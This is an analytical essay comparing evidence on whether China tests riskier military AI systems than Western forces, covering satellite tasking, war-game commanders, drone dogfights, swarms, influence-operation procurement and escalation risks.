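Ukraine's forces use AI mainly to finish an attack that a person has begun. A pilot flies a small drone by video, finds a vehicle and locks on to it. Software then follows the vehicle's image and steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

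Under American rules this counts as semi-autonomous, because a person selects the target and the software only homes in on it. The Pentagon has paid the company Auterion to supply 33,000 guidance kits for this technology.

In October 2023 *New Scientist* reported that Ukraine's Saker Scout drones, which can recognise dozens of types of military equipment, had attacked on a small scale without an operator's approval. Glavcom reports that Ukraine and Russia increasingly rely on autonomous attack systems. There are no reliable counts of such attacks, and a country under invasion has reasons to accept errors that a peacetime army would not.

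### Where the line falls

Western governments are clearest in refusing to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control over all actions critical to that decision. Britain and France also reject fully autonomous lethal weapons, but neither country's definition clearly covers a drone that hunts for a particular type of vehicle inside a limited area. The United States has no equivalent ban. Some of its suppliers have set stricter limits than its armed forces, and the Pentagon punished one of them for doing so.

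American officials allow an offensive weapon that selects its own targets if it passes the two reviews, or if the deputy secretary waives them. Western and allied forces already treat many other activities as normal, including letting guns fire automatically at incoming missiles, using AI to draft target lists, and supplying drones that steer themselves into a target after a person has chosen it. They can also run early experiments, including dogfights between an AI pilot and a crewed jet, if the tests have suitable safeguards.

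## Does Beijing test riskier systems than Western militaries do?

No public evidence shows that Chinese forces have given machines more freedom to use force than Western forces have. The best-known Chinese cases involve a satellite's camera, a computer war game, two small drones and a purchase notice. Chinese systems look less proven, and the PLA seems to want some of them for purposes that a Western military would find hard to defend, such as influencing people inside China. It is harder to judge whether these systems make a war more likely to escalate.

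### Where the claim comes from

An early version of the claim grew out of one newspaper story. *China scientists carry out 'rule-breaking' AI experiment in space* (Chen, 2023), published in the South China Morning Post, reported that researchers at Wuhan University had let a program direct a satellite for a day. Four days later, BGR's *This is what happened when China let AI control a satellite* (2023) described the researchers as "playing things a little loose". In Fox News' *'No one knows' when AI technologies will reach artificial general intelligence*, the commentator Gordon Chang took the experiment as proof that China was "roaring ahead" while Americans wanted to pause and sort out the risks. He argued that because "Chinese communists will do anything," the United States had to match them step for step.

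Fox News also interviewed Charles Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. He did not think the program was particularly revolutionary, because every major satellite operator automates some of its work and companies such as BlackSky already used similar software. Chang was drawing a conclusion about American AI policy from a test that Clancy considered fairly routine.

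President Trump's June 2026 memorandum later made a similar claim, accusing unnamed competitors of using military AI with little human oversight, but it also gave no example. Chinese officials point instead to American use of AI in war. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that AI had moved from a supporting role to a key one on the battlefield, citing AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran.

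### Four meanings of "riskier"

The drone that hunts for radar trucks can be riskier than a rival's in four ways. First, the PLA may give it more control over the use of force by letting it attack without human approval, while a Western army makes a soldier approve each strike. Second, even if both armies require approval, the Chinese drone is less proven if engineers tried its software on only one range. Third, the PLA could use the same recognition software to pick out protesters in a crowd, an aim Western militaries reject however well the software works. Fourth, if the radar also gives warning of nuclear missiles, destroying it could make the other side fear a nuclear attack, so the strike would carry a high risk of escalation even if a general had approved it.

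People often treat evidence of one kind of risk as proof of another. More testing would help with an unproven drone but not with a harmful purpose, and requiring human approval would do little about a faulty target recogniser if the soldier giving approval trusts it. Risk also depends on who is in danger during the test. A computer war game endangers nobody, however much authority the program has in the game.

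### A satellite that chose its own pictures

Qimingxing 1 is a small Earth observation satellite whose camera is idle when no user has asked for a picture. A team led by Wang Mi at Wuhan University wanted to use that idle time. *Semantic Description Driven Autonomous Mission Planning Method for QMX-1* describes how they built a worldwide database of places to observe, which lists a description of each place and the kind of imagery it requires. They then wrote a program to schedule pictures of the most valuable places, tried it on the satellite and judged the method feasible.

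Chen presented the test as an attempt to see what an AI would do on its own. He reported that a program on the ground directed the satellite for 24 hours without human orders or intervention, and that nobody explained why it had picked places such as Patna in India and Osaka in Japan. He noted that Patna is home to an Indian regiment that fought Chinese troops in 2020, and that US Navy ships sometimes visit Osaka. The engineers had given the program a database of targets, which partly explains its choices. How they scored those targets matters more than the day without orders, since high scores for ports and garrisons would make the program useful for military reconnaissance.

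Wang's most quoted line was that the approach "breaks the existing rules in mission planning". He was referring to the custom that satellites wait for assignments, but "rule-breaking" in the headline sounds like a breach of safety rules. IFLScience went further and suggested that the program was either intelligent beyond human comprehension or made no sense.

The program had little control over the satellite. It chose where the camera pointed, but BGR reported that it could not change the satellite's orbit or course. It ran on the ground, so its instructions had to go through a ground station, where operators could presumably have blocked them.

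Western researchers have given AI more control over a satellite than that. Germany's University of Würzburg announced in *World Premiere in Space* (2025) that its AI had controlled a satellite's orientation in orbit. An orientation error can turn the solar panels away from the sun, which endangers a satellite more than a wasted photograph does. *Orbiting satellite uses AI to reorient itself* also describes two American projects. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has used AI to point a satellite's camera away from cloud, and the US Naval Research Laboratory is preparing a system that would let a satellite calibrate its signal and exchange data by itself.

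### A commander in a war game

*Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* (Chen, 2024) describes a "virtual commander" at a college of the PLA's National Defence University in Shijiazhuang. The program had supreme command over all the services in large computer war games. It copied the experience, personality and flaws of human commanders, and Chen wrote that it was "learning and growing fast".

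The engineers' own paper, *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025), describes a more modest aim, solving a practical problem in testing war plans. Planners want to run a plan through a simulator many times, but the simulated headquarters cannot make good decisions, so people have to play the commanders. If each run took a team of officers one day, a thousand runs would take nearly three years. A program that played a campaign in ten minutes could finish them in a week. The EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* also reports that the program can stand in when a game has too few human commanders.

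Jia and colleagues defined the virtual commander's role and designed models of how it should think and act, drawing on research into how people make decisions in real situations. They called the result a feasible way to run "man-not-in-loop" experiments. The phrase here means simulations without human players, though in an argument about weapons it would mean a machine that attacks without approval.

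Jia and colleagues designed the AI commander to work inside a simulator from the start, although Chen's headline said that the scientists had "caged" it. Chen also stressed that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces, since only the Central Military Commission may mobilise the PLA. That rule makes it unlikely that a program would command real troops, though a laboratory simulation hardly tests the rule.

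The idea was not new either. *Commander Behavior and Course of Action Selection in JWARS* (Vakas, Prince and colleagues, 2001) described a simulated commander for an American model of joint warfare. This commander assessed the situation and chose a course of action, while a second model biased its decisions towards a particular leadership style. The American and Chinese programs share a less dramatic risk, that planners may trust misleading results. If the simulated enemy commander is always a little too cautious, a bad plan can look good even after a thousand runs.

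Jia's article appeared in *Command Control and Simulation*, the Chinese journal that also published the paper behind the mistaken Baidu story. Pekingnology found that the experiments reported in that earlier paper consisted of three prompts that researchers typed in by hand. Two concerned an American attack on Libya, and the third came with a map of a war between American and Iraqi forces. The newspaper had described the process as "completely free of human involvement", a phrase Pekingnology traced to a misreading of the Chinese for "fully automatic".

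### Dogfights with and without people on board

China's best-known test of AI air combat used real aircraft with nobody on board. South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report* describes a fight between two small fixed-wing drones, one flown by an onboard AI and the other by a human on the ground. The human moved first and the AI got behind him. He dived to try to make it crash into the ground, but it waited for him to pull up. The team stopped the fight after about 90 seconds because he could not shake it off.

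The project leader, Huang Jiangtao, works at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Centre, a PLA institute in Sichuan. He co-wrote *Air combat maneuver decision-making test based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which the team submitted in October 2022, so the flight took place before then. In deep reinforcement learning, a program practises a task many times, usually in a simulator, and gradually favours the actions that earn it a better score. The paper's references include several Chinese articles about the Pentagon research programme that produced the AI-flown F-16, so the Chinese engineers were studying American work.

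Huang's team acknowledged that a small aircraft can carry little computing power, that the real world is less predictable than a simulator, and that the AI still had to train on a large computer on the ground. The team designed its decision-making to be independent of any particular aircraft, which the newspaper took to mean that the AI could fly almost any PLA fighter. A 90-second fight between two small drones is weak evidence for that. Beating a man on the ground, who cannot feel his aircraft move, is also easier than beating a pilot in a cockpit. TweakTown's *AI-powered fighter pilot beats humans in real dogfight* nevertheless referred to "human fighter pilots", although the AI had beaten only one man.

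In December 2022 the US Air Force let an AI fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, against simulated opponents with a human pilot on board to supervise. A failure could have killed the pilot, whereas a Chinese failure would have destroyed only a drone or two. The Americans increased the danger in September 2023, when the X-62A first flew against a real F-16 with a person in it. Fortune (2024) reported that there had been about two dozen such flights by May 2024 and that some versions of the AI were beating human pilots.

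Frank Kendall, then the US Air Force secretary, rode in the X-62A that month. The two jets came within about 300 metres, and he described the contest as "roughly an even fight", according to the South China Morning Post. The newspaper also reported that analysts in China feared the AI-flown jet would give the United States an edge. In public tests, then, American forces have taken more physical risk, although they used safety pilots and had already made many flights. The PLA may have secretly flown AI in full-sized fighters.

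### The psychological warfare vehicle

In a 2024 notice on a PLA purchasing platform, a buyer requested a mobile unit that could create deepfake videos and project them by laser onto buildings and landmarks. Georgetown researchers collected the notice, and The Wall Street Journal described it. Robot dogs and drones would scout for the unit. An uncrewed ground vehicle would carry a "consciousness intervention system", which would aim sound at people at a volume almost high enough to rupture their eardrums.

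Nothing public shows that anyone built the unit, so its safeguards are unknown. Bresnick cautioned that the PLA might never acquire it. It would therefore be premature to say China has a sonic weapon, though the notice shows that someone in the PLA was willing to spend money on the idea.

Probasco and colleagues found other similar requests. One was for portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet, and another was for portable systems to work alongside translating loudspeakers and drones that address crowds. A third was for a language model to gather information about people across the internet and analyse them as targets for influence. A fourth was for a simulator of social engineering, which means tricking people into revealing secrets or weakening their own security. The researchers also cite reports that China uses generative AI in campaigns to influence politics in Taiwan.

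Western militaries want some of the same tools. According to the NATO Modelling & Simulation Centre of Excellence's *Overview of submitted abstracts for CA2X2 forum 2024* (2024), the alliance defines cognitive warfare as activities to "influence, protect, or disrupt" how people think in order to gain an advantage. In March 2023, The Intercept reported that US Special Operations Command had asked for deepfake technology for influence operations. Reuters found in 2024 that the US military had used fake social media accounts during the pandemic to discredit a Chinese vaccine in the Philippines. As for the sound device, the US Navy has long had loudspeakers that can direct painfully loud sound at approaching boats.

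The clearest difference is in Tibet, where the PLA appears to have wanted deepfakes for use on people its own government rules. US law generally bars the Pentagon from spending money on propaganda inside the United States. The researchers presume the aim was to manipulate Tibetan opinion, although the PLA might also have meant the equipment for troops near the Indian border.

### Swarms and headquarters software

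Chinese military writers are enthusiastic about swarms. In October 2024, a group of theorists quoted by The Wall Street Journal predicted that unmanned systems would become "the main fighting force". Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation sees a growing consensus in Chinese military writing that autonomous systems could outperform people on specific tactical missions. According to The Decoder, the PLA's procurement documents include plans for swarms that find and track targets and coordinate attacks on their own.

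State television showed one soldier controlling a swarm, but the swarm was doing reconnaissance, so the footage doesn't show how the PLA would control an attack. The Pentagon has similar ambitions. Under its Replicator program, it tried and failed to obtain software for commanding large mixed swarms, and its new targeting doctrine suggests that fully autonomous systems may become necessary. Ukrainian forces have reportedly already let drones attack without an operator's approval. Neither side has published enough about its trials to show whose swarms fail more often.

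Headquarters software is easier to compare because the United States used it in the war with Iran, while the PLA has to rely on exercises, simulations and other countries' wars. Defense One describes a Chinese company, U-Tenet, whose military AI draws on more than 300 terabytes of imagery and can take in live data from conflicts such as the one in Ukraine. Such data could train a model to recognize a damaged Russian tank, but could not show whether a Chinese brigade can act on the model's advice in time.

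The two militaries also describe the future in similar terms. A study that Desmarais cites found *PLA Daily* articles in which a commander states his intent and AI systems act as "digital staff officers", assigning tasks and coordinating units as the fight develops. The Pentagon's doctrine describes future systems that start actions while humans monitor them. NBR considers the Chinese version, a "command brain", a distant prospect.

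The American and Chinese militaries differ more in what they want the software to do. According to The Decoder, American decision tools focus on planning and managing forces, while the PLA also wants systems that identify the political views of foreign populations, predict unrest and manipulate what an adversary perceives.

### What is public about Chinese testing

The PLA has published a summary of its 2022 testing regulations, but otherwise it publishes very little about its trials and very few results. Arms suppliers also work to national military standards and often advertise their certificates. One widely used standard covers quality management and another covers software development. Both concern how a firm organises its work, so a company could meet them and still deliver a program that mistakes buses for missile launchers.

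Outsiders can see some of the test ranges. Satellite photographs have shown GJ-11 drones at the Malan test base, for instance, and the air combat paper came from an aerodynamic research institute. But the photographs do not show how many times an operator had to take over a drone.

Chinese researchers sometimes publish bad news. RUSI's *The Humble Brag* discusses a Chinese war game, made public in January 2025, in which American missiles sank one of the Chinese navy's best destroyers. The paper suggests the story also hinted at advanced Chinese electronic warfare, and it questions what message the PLA was sending. A published defeat can be a boast, a request for money or an honest finding, and readers outside the PLA usually cannot tell which.

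The United States publishes much more. The Pentagon's operational test office issues an annual report that names systems with poor results, although Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half in May 2025. Other failures come out through the press. In August 2025 Reuters reported that two autonomous boats had collided during a US Navy test off California after one stalled because of a software fault. The Navy had not announced the collision.

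There is no comparable public report of an accident with a Chinese military AI system, but China keeps much larger accidents quiet. In 2024, American officials revealed that a new Chinese nuclear-powered submarine had sunk beside a pier in Wuhan months earlier. Satellite photographs had shown cranes gathered at the spot. A drone swarm that gets lost over a desert would be easier to hide, because it may leave nothing for satellites to photograph.

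If few accidents become public, a year without a reported one is weak evidence that a programme is careful. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful programme has two serious accidents a year, a reckless one has 20, and each accident has a 1 per cent chance of becoming public. The careful programme would go a year without a public accident 98 per cent of the time, and the reckless one 82 per cent of the time. Someone who initially thought the two kinds of programme equally likely would lower the chance of recklessness only from 50 per cent to about 45 per cent after such a year. If half of all accidents became public, a year without a public accident would almost rule out the reckless programme.

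Even a full list of accidents would be hard to interpret without the number of trials. Ten crashes in 1,000 test flights is a lower crash rate than one in ten. A military that crashes many drones in testing may also lose fewer in battle.

### Would China's political system lead to more risk?

There are good reasons to expect the PLA to take more risks than Western militaries. China has no independent press to publish leaks from test engineers and no independent courts to hear claims from people whose property a test damages. Journalists, auditors and members of Congress have exposed many of the American and Israeli problems with military AI. In China, an officer who thinks a trial is dangerous can complain only within the Party and the PLA, possibly to the person who ordered it.

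Courts are the weaker part of this argument, because American soldiers generally cannot sue their government for injuries in the course of their service, and judges rarely examine weapons tests. A free press and an elected legislature matter more, because officials who expect faults to be exposed have a reason to fix them first.

Matt McInnis, then at the Institute for the Study of War, told Fox News that Xi doubts the loyalty and ability of his personnel, and that this creates pressure to use AI to make up for their shortcomings. This is another reason for concern, because a leader who thinks his officers are incompetent may prefer a flawed AI system to their judgment.

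The same distrust could also make him cautious about machines. McInnis wondered whether China would develop AI that it could trust and control. Frank O'Donnell told Desmarais that fully autonomous weapons were probably not China's goal, because the government has so often emphasised human control. A growing number of *PLA Daily* articles say that a commander should make the final decision, which fits that view. The fears about unreliable AI in the 59 Chinese articles that Bresnick studied also fit it.

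Chinese engineers have continued to issue such warnings. MiGFlug's *The J-36's Designers Have a Warning About AI* (2026) describes a June article by Zhang Xianzhe and other engineers at the Chengdu institute that designed the J-20 fighter. Writing in a journal run by the arms company Norinco, they warned about language models that invent answers, a serious problem for anyone designing a stealth aircraft around what an enemy's radar can do. Engineers at the same institute also helped test language models as decision-makers for drone swarms.

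China's lack of a recent war has mixed effects on the risks it takes. Ukraine accepted drones that attack without human approval because Russia had invaded it and was jamming its radio links. The PLA is under no such pressure and can keep testing a doubtful system for another year. But if a war over Taiwan began, commanders would suddenly face that pressure and have to decide whether to trust systems that nobody had used in combat.

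These arguments mostly concern different things, and an army could easily be strict about one and lax about the other. Xi's fear of losing control gives him a reason to be strict about who may authorise an attack, while secrecy makes it easier for the PLA to be lax about whether the software works.

### The pairs compared

The answers below rest on public evidence, and secret programmes could change any of them.

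| Pair | More force handed to machines in China? | Less proven in China? | Aim that Western militaries reject? | Escalation likelier because of China's system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air combat | No; US tests went further | Yes | No | Evidence missing |
| Swarms | Evidence missing on attacks | Unclear; neither side has published enough | No | Evidence missing |
| Decision support | No sign of it | Yes, no wartime use | Partly, where it serves to manipulate or watch populations | Possibly, if it interprets other states' intentions |
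| Influence operations | Unclear; the sound device may not exist | Yes, some of it may never have been built | Yes for use on its own population, less so abroad | Possibly in a Taiwan crisis |

The record on the use of force suggests that China has not taken greater risks than Western militaries. Israel and China have both owned the Harpy, a true autonomous weapon, for decades. American forces let software propose targets in Iran so quickly that careful checking was difficult. Chinese theorists may want to go further, but their articles are not evidence of testing. China's uncrewed submarines are the most important gap in this comparison, because they must often act without contact and nobody outside China knows their orders.

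The case for calling Chinese systems less proven is much stronger. O'Donnell and Bresnick both told Desmarais that China's AI-assisted weapons have not been used in real conflict and rely on simulations, which makes them less realistic than American ones. Defense One concludes that the PLA's investment will pay off only if it can validate these tools under real-world conditions. The lack of real-world testing is dangerous mainly if the PLA goes to war, or believes its simulations and becomes overconfident about winning one, since an unproven system harms few people while it stays on a test range. Combat experience is also imperfect proof, because software that worked against Iran might fail against the PLA's jamming and decoys.

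China's aims differ most from Western ones where the PLA helps control the population. Many of the requests for facial recognition, gait recognition and deepfakes would suit both war and policing, and Probasco and colleagues found evidence that the PLA supplies technology to the police and local officials in regions such as Tibet. Militaries have long deceived foreign enemies, and NATO's definition of cognitive warfare leaves room for this. The objection to the Tibetan request is about who the targets are, and it would stand even if the deepfakes looked harmless and worked perfectly.

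The risk of escalation is the hardest to judge. Probasco and colleagues worry that software that interprets world events for Chinese leaders could complicate signaling between governments. If Washington moved an aircraft carrier away from Taiwan to calm a crisis and said so publicly, a diplomat would probably understand the gesture. A program trained on past wars might instead flag the move as a sign of attack, because warships often leave port areas and spread out before a strike. An opponent could also plant false stories in the news that the program processes.

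The Decoder reports that the PLA is also working on small robots designed to latch onto enemy satellites and disable them. Some American satellites watch for missile launches, so disabling one could look like preparation for a nuclear attack. The danger comes more from the target than from the AI, because a human order to disable the satellite would be just as alarming.

American systems create similar risks for China, whose analysts fear that AI will help the United States find Chinese nuclear weapons. Lora Saalman of SIPRI, the Swedish research institute, wrote in February 2026 that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. Comparing the two countries would require knowing how each side's leaders use their software in a crisis, and neither government publishes that.

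In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), Melanie Sisson of Brookings in the US and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in China treat the danger as shared, and each proposes safeguards. According to The Straits Times, Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang proposed a ban on AI launching cyberattacks on nuclear command systems by itself and a military hotline for AI incidents, because automated exchanges in cyberspace could escalate before anyone had time to intervene. He also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", warning that without one, each government could use the term to justify different levels of autonomy.
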